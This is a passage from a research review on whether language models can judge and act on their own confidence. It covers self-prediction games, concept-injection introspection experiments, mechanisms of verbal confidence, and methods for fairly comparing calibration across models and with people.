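| The model picks an option at random | It does better than chance on questions it first got wrong |
| The model picks an implausible option | When it switches, it usually chooses the option it ranked second at baseline |
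| The model adds noise to its choice | Its entropy is no higher in the game than at baseline |

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had, on both multiple-choice sets, a raised change rate that none of these explanations could account for. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 passed the first two checks but had higher entropy in the game.

Even the GPT models may not have used knowledge of themselves. If every reader would find the same option most tempting, a model could avoid it because the prompt appears to rule out the obvious answer. To find out, a tester would need to have a second model try to avoid the first model's answers.

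Results differed between the two games. OpenAI's models did best in the Second Chance Game, although they were reluctant to delegate in the other game. When Grok 3 passed a question to its teammate, it sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given, and on factual questions this often matched its baseline answer. But its change rate in the Second Chance Game did not rise on the same short-answer questions, which suggests that it could produce its earlier answer but not use it to choose a different one.

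Models were also more likely to change an answer when their baseline entropy was high. Ackerman expects the opposite from people, because someone who can imagine their earlier answer should repeat it only when they are unsure what it was. This may be because a strongly preferred answer is hard for a model to override even when the model could have predicted it, which would be a failure of control.

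### Knowing a limit and acting on it

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested 16 models from eight labs to measure the gap between monitoring and control. The benchmark has four levels. The first tests whether a model can judge its chances of success in a single subject, and the second tests whether that judgement carries over to tasks that need the same skill. The third tests whether the model can predict its success on tasks that combine two subjects, and the fourth tests whether it acts on what it knows about its abilities.

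These levels do not correspond to orders of judgement. Predicting success on a task that needs both history and arithmetic is still a second-order judgement, and handing the task to someone else is control. The model does not judge at any level whether its confidence was appropriate.

The combined tasks exposed heavy overconfidence. In the larger version of the test, with 112 tasks covering every pair of eight subjects, each model's average confidence was above 73 percent and its accuracy below 54 percent. Wang summarises the problem with a score for the extra error that combining subjects causes:

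> Compositional calibration error = average of (error on the combined task − error in the main subject alone)

Here "error" is the absolute difference between predicted and actual accuracy. If a model predicts 80 percent on a combined task but gets 30, and predicts 70 percent in the main subject but gets 60, its extra error is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The models scored from 0.43 to 0.76, and from 0.50 to 0.94 in an earlier version with about 25 tasks.

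This formula may exaggerate the failure. If a model attempts each combined task only once, its accuracy on that task is either 0 or 1, so the formula would count a perfectly calibrated model with 50 percent confidence as 50 points off every time. Average confidence and accuracy are safer evidence, and they show that every model was overconfident, though a hard task in a single subject might also produce overconfidence.

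Another of Wang's measures, the "MIRROR gap", is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it simply answers. It does not measure overconfidence, because it does not depend on the size of the bets or on which accuracy is higher.

To study control, Wang used 597 two-part tasks, with each part needing a different skill. The main outcome was the confident failure rate, the share of parts in a model's weak subjects that it attempted alone and got wrong. A subject counted as weak if the model's accuracy in it was below the model's own median.

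| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gets no information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own earlier scores | 60.5% |
| It also gets an instruction on how to act on them | 51.4% |
| A program uses the scores to decide for the model | 14.3% |

The second row is the best evidence of a control problem. Wang gave the models the relevant knowledge, so they didn't have to monitor anything, but their behaviour hardly changed. An explicit instruction helped somewhat.

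The last row measures the program rather than the model. Parts that the program hands over never count as failures, so handing over everything would produce a failure rate of zero. About 39 percent of the handovers were unnecessary. When the handed-over parts went to a helper that was right about half the time, the whole system's success rate rose from 37.3 to 47.5 percent. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than one would expect from the drop in the table.

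Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, looked for the same gap in how much effort models put into problems. They had nine models rate their chances before solving a problem and rate their answer afterwards. Both ratings predicted which answers would be right, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when they were less sure. Only the earlier rating could have guided the reasoning. More effort is also not always the right response to low confidence, because some problems may be too hard for the model.

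The researchers then built a program to act on Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings. They trained a simple classifier on 100 separate problems to turn the two ratings into a decision to keep the answer or try again. The prompt for each new attempt included the earlier answers and the reasons for their ratings, but not the earlier reasoning, which might have led to the same mistake. If there was more than one attempt, the program made a final call to choose between them.

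This raised accuracy from 48.3 to 56.9 percent on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model combine them reached 53.7 percent at almost twice the cost.

It is less clear that the ratings produced the gain. On a sample of 100 problems, the program got 47.0 percent right, compared with 45.7 percent for random retries with the same average number of attempts and 44.0 percent for a single attempt. The 95 percent confidence interval for the program's score ran from 37 to 57 percent, so its lead over random retries could easily be due to chance.

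The ratings also seem to have depended mostly on the problem, although Cao and colleagues had asked Claude about its answer. The later rating had a median standard deviation of 0.05 across attempts at the same problem, compared with 0.27 across different problems. Always choosing the attempt with the highest rating gave 44.0 percent accuracy, no better than a single attempt.

Deciding whether to search the web also tests control, because the model has to recognise when its memory is not enough. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compared questions that any capable model should be able to answer from memory with questions about information that no model could have seen in training, such as one day's market report. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 percent of the questions about unseen information and on only 2 of 200 of the others.

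Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the 191 questions that required it, and answered 38 of those 39 correctly. It declined to answer 90 of the other 152, where it seems to have detected that it lacked the information but did not use the tool that could supply it. This is an easy test of monitoring, though, because a mention of one day's market prices is enough to show that a question needs a search.

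Better calibration may not make a model act in line with its stated confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models placed bets that did not match the confidence they stated, and some stronger, better calibrated models acted less consistently than weaker ones.

### Concept injection

Choices reveal a model's internal state only indirectly. In concept injection, researchers change that state themselves, so they know what an accurate report would be. Each trial has four steps:

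1. Record the model's activations as it reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Multiply the list by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at one layer, which is one of the successive stages of the network's computation.
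4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

On control trials, the researchers ask the same question without injecting anything.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier text. It must also have registered the state before putting it into words, because injecting the concept "bread" into a model's activations may just make it say "bread". Lindsey does not demonstrate this last condition directly, but counts a success only if the model reports an injection before mentioning the concept and then names the concept correctly.

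At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 control trials, and injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The model seemed to notice injections less often without the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies to injections suggested that it had noticed one.

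### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 4 to 54 percent of coherent trials and Llama on 4 to 32 percent. Neither model named the right concept on more than 14 percent at any layer.

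The wrong guesses show how little the models detected about what had changed. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partly detected the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it.

Three further experiments separated noticing from naming:

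- The researchers made the model's earlier acknowledgement read "Bread." instead of "Ok." before injecting bread. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6 to 24 percent, while its detection rate never rose by more than about 11 points at any layer.
- When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, Qwen noticed injections almost as often as before but mentioned the concept much less at later layers.
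- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words in one condition.

Some of the detection was probably a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said on 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on layers where it said yes much more often about its own injections. They ran only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Neither model reported an injection on any of them, but with so few trials, Qwen's true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10 percent.

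Some evidence suggests that models can notice a change in their activations and also partly identify it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers altered Qwen-32B's activations only during the first part of a conversation and asked the model about the change afterwards. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent. Under some prompts, the replies also carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. This is evidence against the view that models detect a change without any access to its content, but it remains unclear whether noticing the change and naming the concept share a mechanism.

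### How Gemma detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the process inside Gemma 3 27B. By default, a set of internal features called gates pushes the model towards answering "No". Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, respond weakly to different kinds of unusual activity. When an injection activates enough evidence carriers, they suppress the gates, and the model can report that it has noticed something.

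To test this, the researchers kept the injection in place but returned the most important gates to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. They measured naming separately by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and letting it supply the concept. The naming success rate fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent, so naming depends largely on other parts of the network.

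The ability to detect injections came from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, reliable detection first appeared after training that contrasted preferred replies with rejected ones.

This mechanism shows that a "yes" answer can depend on the model's internal state. It still resembles the smoke alarm in Singh and colleagues' argument, because the gates respond to abnormal activity and the experiments do not show that the model represents this activity as its own thought.

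### Where stated confidence comes from

A confidence rating also depends on an internal state that researchers can alter. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests whether the model takes the rating directly from the signal that produced the answer or needs a second computation. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and then the request for a rating.

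A representation of confidence formed at the line break, before any request for a rating. Pushing the activations there towards high or low confidence moved the rating in the same direction, but pushing the activations one position later had no effect.

The researchers then copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating. Copying between two high-confidence questions changed the rating much less, so the activations carried information about confidence and not only the content of the answer.

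Two results suggest that the model uses a second computation to rate its confidence. The probabilities of the words in the answer explained only 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38 percent. Altering the activations at the position that produces the first word of the answer did not change the stated confidence.

A second computation does not always give a better judgement. Word probabilities predicted whether Gemma was right with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for its stated confidence. This may be because a model reports how committed it is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests.

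The researchers call this a second-order account, but the term describes the mechanism, not what the rating is about. A separate computation need not be about the model itself. Gemma formed the representation by processing a question and an answer as text, so it might judge the same answer from someone else in much the same way.

### Second order, but not yet third

A model's decision to pass a question to a teammate, search or try again depends on a second-order judgement of whether it can answer correctly by itself. The experiments on verbal confidence examine where these judgements come from. The Second Chance Game is also second-order, but it tests whether a model can tell what its answer would be, whether or not that answer is correct. Concept injection does not fit the first-, second- or third-order categories, because "I detect an injected thought" is a claim about the model's activations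 rather than about an answer.

None of these experiments tests third-order judgement, but two of the methods could. In a choice-based version, the model would rate its confidence in two answers and then choose which rating a teammate should rely on. The teammate would keep the corresponding answer if its rating was above 50 percent and discard it otherwise. The model would earn a point if the teammate kept a correct answer or discarded a wrong one. As with any third-order test, the tester would have to check whether a finer confidence scale predicted the better choice equally well.

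The other version would alter the model's confidence directly. A tester could push the activations at the line break towards high confidence, let the model state an inflated rating, stop the intervention and ask in the same conversation whether the rating was too high. For comparison, the tester would insert the same rating without altering the activations. The text would be identical in both cases, so any difference in the answers must come from the model's internal state. If the model said "too high" more often after the intervention, it would have detected something wrong with its own confidence, whereas saying so less often would mean that the inflated signal had distorted its third-order judgement as well.

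## How frontier models differ, and how to compare them fairly

Three large comparisons have measured how well models judge their own answers. Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, ran two of them and has since corrected errors in both datasets. The corrections changed several of the main results, so the figures below use corrected data where it exists.

### Thirty-three models on one exam

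In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The models answered with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Their AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is about chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. When Cacioli split the questions at random and scored every model on both halves, the two sets correlated at 0.87, so the differences between models on this exam are mostly not noise.

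The questions fell into six subject groups of 250. The table shows the average AUROC of the 33 models in each group.

| Subject group | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Law, medicine and other applied subjects | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral questions | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, the applied subjects scored higher than every group except factual recall, and no other pair of groups differed significantly. The models' average accuracy on the applied questions was the lowest of the six groups, at 83 percent, so these questions weren't easier. Cacioli suggests, though nobody has tested this, that a professional question often depends on one specific fact, which a model either remembers or doesn't, whereas a formal problem has several plausible steps that can go wrong.

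The order of subjects holds for the 33 models as a group but is weak evidence about any one of them. A typical model's six scores on one half of the questions correlated at only 0.16 with its six scores on the other half. The correlation is low because there are too few errors to work with. Half of the scores for a single model and subject are based on 20 errors or fewer.

An AUROC based on only a few errors can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, where it made only seven errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for natural science was still narrow, from 0.469 to 0.497, probably because all seven errors had the highest confidence rating. If so, resampling them would always give the same ratings. One more error, with very low confidence, could have raised the score to about 0.55.

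### Confident throughout, withdrawing throughout or selective

In Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, the main score for the 20 models is:

> Withdrawal difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

This equals the type-2 hit rate minus the type-2 false-alarm rate. Cacioli describes three patterns. Five models, four of them Gemini, kept at least 95 percent of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly everything. Eight models were selective, with an average difference of at least 15 points. The other six had no single pattern. These labels are conventions, because moving the cut-offs by 5 points changes the label of 9 or 10 models.

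Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with an average difference of 39.4 points over five tasks. The average gives each task equal weight, even if the model made few errors on it. On one task with 88 questions, Sonnet made two errors. It withdrew both of them (100%) and 6 of its 86 right answers (7%), a difference of 93 points. That task accounts for almost half of its overall score. If we pool the answers from all five tasks, Sonnet's difference is 24.8 points and it drops to fifth place.

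The battery's best-known claim, that accuracy and sensitivity ranks are largely inverted, conflicts with a correlation reported in the same paper. The correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal difference is +0.16, but an inversion would require a strongly negative one. Some individual models do fit the claim. With DeepSeek R1 excluded, GLM-5 ranked first in accuracy but ninth in sensitivity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th in accuracy and second in sensitivity.

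The paper cites Cacioli's study of small open models as support, but the reversal reported in that study disappeared once Cacioli corrected the marking. The survey by Liu and colleagues repeats another claim from an early version of the study, that AUROC and the meta-d′ ratio rank models in opposite orders. Cacioli no longer calculates that ratio for open questions.

*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed the battery using only the five tasks with fixed answer keys, a total of 452 questions. In the sixth task, DeepSeek R1 had declined to answer 71 questions, and the software recorded these as confident errors, making it look as if R1 trusted its wrong answers more than its right ones. On the other five tasks, R1 kept only 24 answers but made only six errors, too few errors to tell whether its withdrawals were related to accuracy.

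For the other 19 models, the corrected figures give a rank correlation of −0.15 between accuracy and the withdrawal difference. If we instead measure sensitivity by r, the ordinary correlation between keeping an answer and being right, its rank correlation with accuracy is +0.19. With only 19 models, we can't distinguish either rank correlation from zero. A model's accuracy on this battery is therefore a poor guide to its sensitivity.

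The choice between these two measures also changes the order of the models, although both use the same answers:

| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Withdrawal difference | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 47 | 78 of 405 | 40 points (1st) | 0.29 (4th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 of 28 | 53 of 424 | 27 points (2nd) | 0.19 (10th) |
| GLM-5 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 432 | 19 points (8th) | 0.32 (1st) |
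| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 30 | 0 of 422 | 10 points (15th) | 0.31 (3rd) |

GPT-5.4 caught more than a third of its errors but also withdrew 53 correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew only three answers, all of them wrong. A user would prefer GPT-5.4 if missed errors matter more to them than needless withdrawals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro if not.

### A 47-point gap within one model

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested eight models on five tasks of 10 to 24 questions each. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on one task, with 88 out of 100, and lowest on another, with 41. Most of this 47-point gap comes from the scoring, though Oliveira's conclusion that a model can adjust its confidence well in one setting and fail to do so in another may still be true.

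The two tasks use different scales. In the first, models answered 24 questions with a number and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. In the second, they answered 12 factual questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100:

> First score = 100 × (correlation between confidence and correctness + 1) ÷ 2
>
> Second score = 100 × (1 − Brier score) − penalties

A model whose confidence is unrelated to its correctness scores 50 on the first task. On the second, a model that gives 100 every time and gets 8 of the 12 questions right scores 67 before penalties. The same score means different things on the two tasks, so subtracting one from the other is hard to justify.

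The penalties take off up to 20 points if confidence hardly varies and up to 10 if its range is narrow. Oliveira set the penalty thresholds after seeing the data, and other plausible thresholds gave gaps of 30 to 56 points. Flash gave 100 percent confidence to 11 answers and 95 percent to one, and the marking program counted eight of the 12 as right. With these figures, the published formula gives a score of 67 before penalties and 41 after them, but Oliveira reports 60 before penalties.

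Two of the four answers marked wrong were correct, but the program failed to match them to the key. It rejected "Lord Ismay" as NATO's first Secretary-General because the key had "Hastings Ismay", and it rejected a list of Nobel laureates because one name included a middle initial. If both were marked right, Flash would score 57 after penalties and 83 before them, the latter only 5 points below its score on the first task.

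Flash reported almost the same confidence on all 12 questions, and a user relying on a cut-off of 80 percent would not have checked any of its answers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Next 80B didn't vary their confidence at all. The change of scale may also have contributed to Flash's behaviour. Oliveira rejects this because the tasks share a format, but one scale runs to 10 and the other to 100. Dai and Wang found that the choice of scale alone can change how informative a model's ratings are.

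Some of the other figures need checking too. Oliveira reports that DeepSeek R1 got eight of 12 questions right, never varied its confidence and scored 62, but under the published formula such a model could score no more than 48. On the first task, GLM-5 came fourth by the ordinary correlation but last by rank correlation, at 0.12. Flash came first by both, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The 95 percent confidence intervals for these two rank correlations overlap (0.14 to 0.80 for Flash and −0.34 to 0.54 for GLM-5), so 24 questions are too few to separate even the first model from the last.

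Oliveira also recruited 69 people through LinkedIn, Slack and direct contact, and gave them a set of 30 questions. Almost all had a degree, and 88 percent used AI daily. On the first task, the correlation between their confidence and correctness was 0.21 across 125 replies. Oliveira had predicted that more educated people would score higher, but the correlation between education and score was −0.07. Oliveira then dropped the idea that the test measures stages of development.

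Oliveira also used the panel to test reliability, and had required at least 90 percent agreement and a Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, of at least 0.25. No task met both conditions. The second task had an alpha of 0.66 but less than 90 percent agreement, and the other four had alphas of 0.13 or less. Oliveira fairly describes the whole test as exploratory.

### What the differences consist of

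Models differ partly in how readily they commit to an answer, as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found for factual questions.

A benchmark called AA-Omniscience shows how such thresholds can affect a ranking. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models 6,000 factual questions and lets them decline. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (2025) explains is calculated only from questions the model did not get right:

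> Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + declined questions)

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro got 53 percent of the questions right, more than any other model, but its hallucination rate was 88 percent, meaning it answered about 41 percent of the questions wrongly and declined only about 6 percent. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first on both accuracy and the index but 15th on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. At one point, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent.

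A model can reach a hallucination rate of 1 percent by declining almost every question. The rate is like a type-2 false-alarm rate reported without a hit rate, because it doesn't account for correct answers that the model could have given but withheld. It measures how cautious a model is when it lacks the answer, but not whether the model declined the right questions.

Some differences in sensitivity are real, at least within one kind of test. Cacioli gave 20 models a second sample of MMLU questions, most of them new, and their AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88. But a model's AUROC on MMLU didn't predict its AUROC on the battery (the rank correlation was 0.00). DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly every answer in the battery, yet its 0–100 ratings on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769. Gemma 3 12B withdrew its errors fairly selectively in the battery, but its AUROC on MMLU was 0.505. The two tests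 used different questions and different response formats, so these results don't show which difference was responsible.

Later training may also change a model's confidence, but few comparisons isolate its effect. The cleanest is between Llama 3 8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. In Cacioli's study of word probabilities, normalised information fell from 0.30 to 0.26 after this training on one set of trivia questions and rose from 0.15 to 0.16 on another. These results show no consistent effect, and stated confidence could behave differently.

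### Larger, newer and reasoning models

The battery paper reports, based on a single task with 90 questions, that the withdrawal difference rises with model size in the GPT-5.4 family, falls in the Qwen family and stays flat in the Gemma family. The table adds the pooled results from five tasks and the AUROC from MMLU. Each cell lists values from the smallest model to the largest.

| Models | Difference on one task | Difference on five tasks | MMLU AUROC |
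|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, mini, full | 17.1, 22.4, 27.7 | 10.5, 17.2, 26.8 | 0.58, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Qwen3 80B, 235B, 480B | 30.1, 21.8, 11.2 | 21.5, 24.6, 26.7 | 0.64, 0.62, 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 12B, 27B | 18.3, 18.3, 16.7 | 10.6, 26.4, 7.9 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.57 |

The trend for Qwen reverses when the other four tasks are included. The largest Qwen model is also a coding model, so it differs from the others in more than size. The most consistent result is that the smallest GPT-5.4 model scores lowest in its family on all three measures.

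*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) also found no steady improvement with capability. On 108 forced-choice medical questions, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919, but GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.873, ahead of the larger GPT-4.1 mini at 0.786 and the newer GPT-5 nano at 0.644. GPT-5.5 has no score, apparently because it made no errors.

A newer model may have a higher AUROC than an older one because it is better at doubting its errors, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered the older model's score. Cacioli separated these two causes by looking at questions the older model got wrong with at least 70 percent confidence.

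AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model had learned more answers but was not much better at lowering its confidence when it was wrong. It correctly answered 83 percent of the 321 questions on which Gemma 3 had been confidently wrong, but on the rest its confidence fell by less than 3 points. On 32 questions that only Gemma 4 got wrong, its average confidence was 91 percent.

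Claude Opus improved differently. Its AUROC rose from 0.708 in version 4.1 to 0.798 in version 4.5. Version 4.5 corrected only 35 percent of the 80 confident errors and reported about 8 points less confidence in the rest. Its confidence fell by a similar amount on the questions it corrected, so it may have become more cautious about hard questions in general. AUROC then stayed level in versions 4.6 and 4.7, while accuracy improved.

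A newer model can also be less cautious than its predecessor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the AA-Omniscience index, but answered more often when it was uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50 percent.

The effect of reasoning depends on how the tester asks for confidence. In the battery, DeepSeek R1 withdrew 95 percent of its right answers, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, which Cacioli ran without extended reasoning. Qwen3 80B showed the opposite pattern, with its reasoning version keeping 96 percent of its errors and its ordinary version keeping 73 percent.

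When the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, both reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.769 against 0.734 for V3.2, and the Qwen reasoning model scored 0.745 against 0.637 for its counterpart. R1's gain came mainly from correcting errors, since its confidence in the remaining errors hardly changed. Two pairs are too few to establish a general effect, and R1 and V3.2 differ in more than reasoning.

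### Which generation the results describe

No published study appears to have measured the confidence of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Google completed the Gemini 4 family on 18 November. The table lists each company's newest model among those compared above.

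| Comparison | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli, MMLU | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Cacioli, battery | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Oliveira | Claude Opus 4.6 | none | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Medical reasoning | none | GPT-5.5 | none |
| Servajean and Servajean, two-choice tasks | none | GPT-5 | none |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |

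AA-Omniscience tests the models closest to the current generation, but it measures whether they decline to answer, not how they rate their answers. A different model led each of its three measures. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54 points after its release, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68 percent, and Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate.

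### Screening out confidence that carries no information

Before comparing models, a tester should check that each model's confidence is related to whether its answers are right. Similarly, psychologists don't interpret the scores on a personality questionnaire if the person answered "true" to every item.

Cacioli's screen begins by removing questions the model declined and any ratings that the software filled in. It then divides the remaining ratings into high and low, and applies four checks:

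1. If at least half of the right answers have low confidence, the model may be withdrawing everything.
2. If at least 95 percent of the wrong answers have high confidence, it may be confident about everything.
3. If wrong answers get high confidence more often than right ones, its confidence may point the wrong way.
4. If none of these applies, the model passes only if the 95 percent confidence interval for its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate is entirely above zero.

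A model fails one of the first three checks only if the whole confidence interval indicates a problem. For example, it fails the second only if the interval for the share of wrong answers given with high confidence is entirely above 90 percent. Otherwise the verdict is "indeterminate". In simulations, a model that kept 80 percent of its answers at random passed about half the time without the fourth check and only 2 or 3 percent of the time with it.

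Both invented models from the scoring example pass. Model A's hit rate is 40 points above its false-alarm rate. Model B's is 15 points above, with an interval from about 2 to 37 points, so it passes narrowly.

Of the 20 models in the battery, 15 passed the screen, DeepSeek R1 failed because it withdrew right answers, and four were indeterminate. One of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but 24 are too few to establish that it keeps nearly all of them. Confirming this takes at least 35 wrong answers if a model keeps every one, and 139 if it keeps 95 percent. When Cacioli applied the screen to random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90 percent of the time.

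With 0–100 ratings, whether a model passes depends on the cut-off for a "high" rating. With a cut-off of 50, 24 of the 33 models in the MMLU comparison fail because they almost never give a rating below 50. With a cut-off of 90 or 95, 28 or 29 pass. Passing is also a low standard, since Gemma 3 12B passes with a cut-off of 95 even though its AUROC is 0.505, barely above chance. Cacioli revised the rules using the same data, so they still need to be tested on new models.

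### A procedure for comparing models

1. **Choose the measure first.** Decide what the confidence is for, then fix one main measure and one cut-off before collecting any data. Otherwise it is easy to find some measure on which a favoured model wins.
2. **Use the same questions and settings.** Give every model the same prompts and scale, and the same reasoning setting if possible. TecAdmin reports that users can't turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 and that Anthropic advises leaving out temperature settings. If one model has to reason, let the others reason too, and record any remaining differences.
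3. **Plan for errors.** A model that is right 95 percent of the time needs about 2,800 questions to produce 140 errors. One that is right 70 percent of the time needs fewer than 500, so harder questions save a great deal of work.
4. **Check the inputs.** In the original version of the MMLU comparison, 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 ratings were 50s inserted by software that had found no rating in the reply. Its AUROC was 0.530 with them and 0.800 without them. Report how many replies had no usable rating, since a model that often leaves them out may do so on particular kinds of question.
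5. **Screen each model.** Keep models that fail in the report and state which check they failed, because the user of a model that is always confident needs to know it. Leave them out of any ranking by sensitivity.
6. **Repeat the test and give intervals.** When Cacioli reran GLM-5 three months later, its AUROC on the same 598 questions rose from 0.697 to 0.759, although 98.5 percent of its answers were marked the same way. To compare two models, resample the questions, calculate both scores on each resample and report the interval for the difference between them.
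7. **Allow for accuracy.** On two-choice tasks, report the meta-d′ ratio beside AUROC. On other tasks, add a comparison restricted to questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models then have equal accuracy on identical questions. This version leaves out the contested questions, so it can't show whether either model knows its own particular strengths.
8. **Keep the scores separate.** Report accuracy, sensitivity, calibration and confidence bias in their own columns. Oliveira gives three overall averages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats Claude Opus 4.6 on one of them and loses on the other two.

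A composite score can also mix orders of judgement. Two of Oliveira's five tasks require models to find mistakes in reasoning the tester supplies, which is a first-order judgement. Confidence ratings and decisions to keep an answer, withdraw it or decline a question are all second-order. None of these comparisons ranks models by depth of reflection, and the model with the highest AUROC on MMLU may be no better than the others at judging whether its confidence was appropriate.

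## Comparing models with people

Researchers often give the same test to both people and models, because a human score makes a model's score easier to interpret. But a model may beat people only because the questions were easier for it, or because the people had little reason to try.

### What has to match

Confidence also depends on how hard the questions are for whoever is answering, so using the same questions is not enough. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions. In one set, LifeEval, the model is given a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at which that person will die, and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from life tables, so they could vary the difficulty without changing the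 subject.

With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent and the actual probability was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 percent. The models were therefore overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. If people get 55 percent of a question set right and a model gets 90 percent, the people may look overconfident and the model underconfident, even if both would behave identically on questions they found equally hard. AUROC also tends to rise with accuracy.

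When a model knows far more than people do, the same questions can't be equally difficult for both, so a tester needs two comparisons. One gives the model and people the same questions, to see whose confidence is more useful on those questions. The other gives them different questions, chosen so that both get about the same share right, which is a fairer test of who judges their own answers better.

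Confidence also has to be measured the same way in models and people. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), human experts rated their confidence, but the researchers inferred the models' confidence from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy in both groups. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), Steyvers and Peters point out that confidence inferred from a model's word probabilities tends to track accuracy better than the confidence it states. Comparing models' inferred confidence with people's stated confidence therefore probably favours the models.

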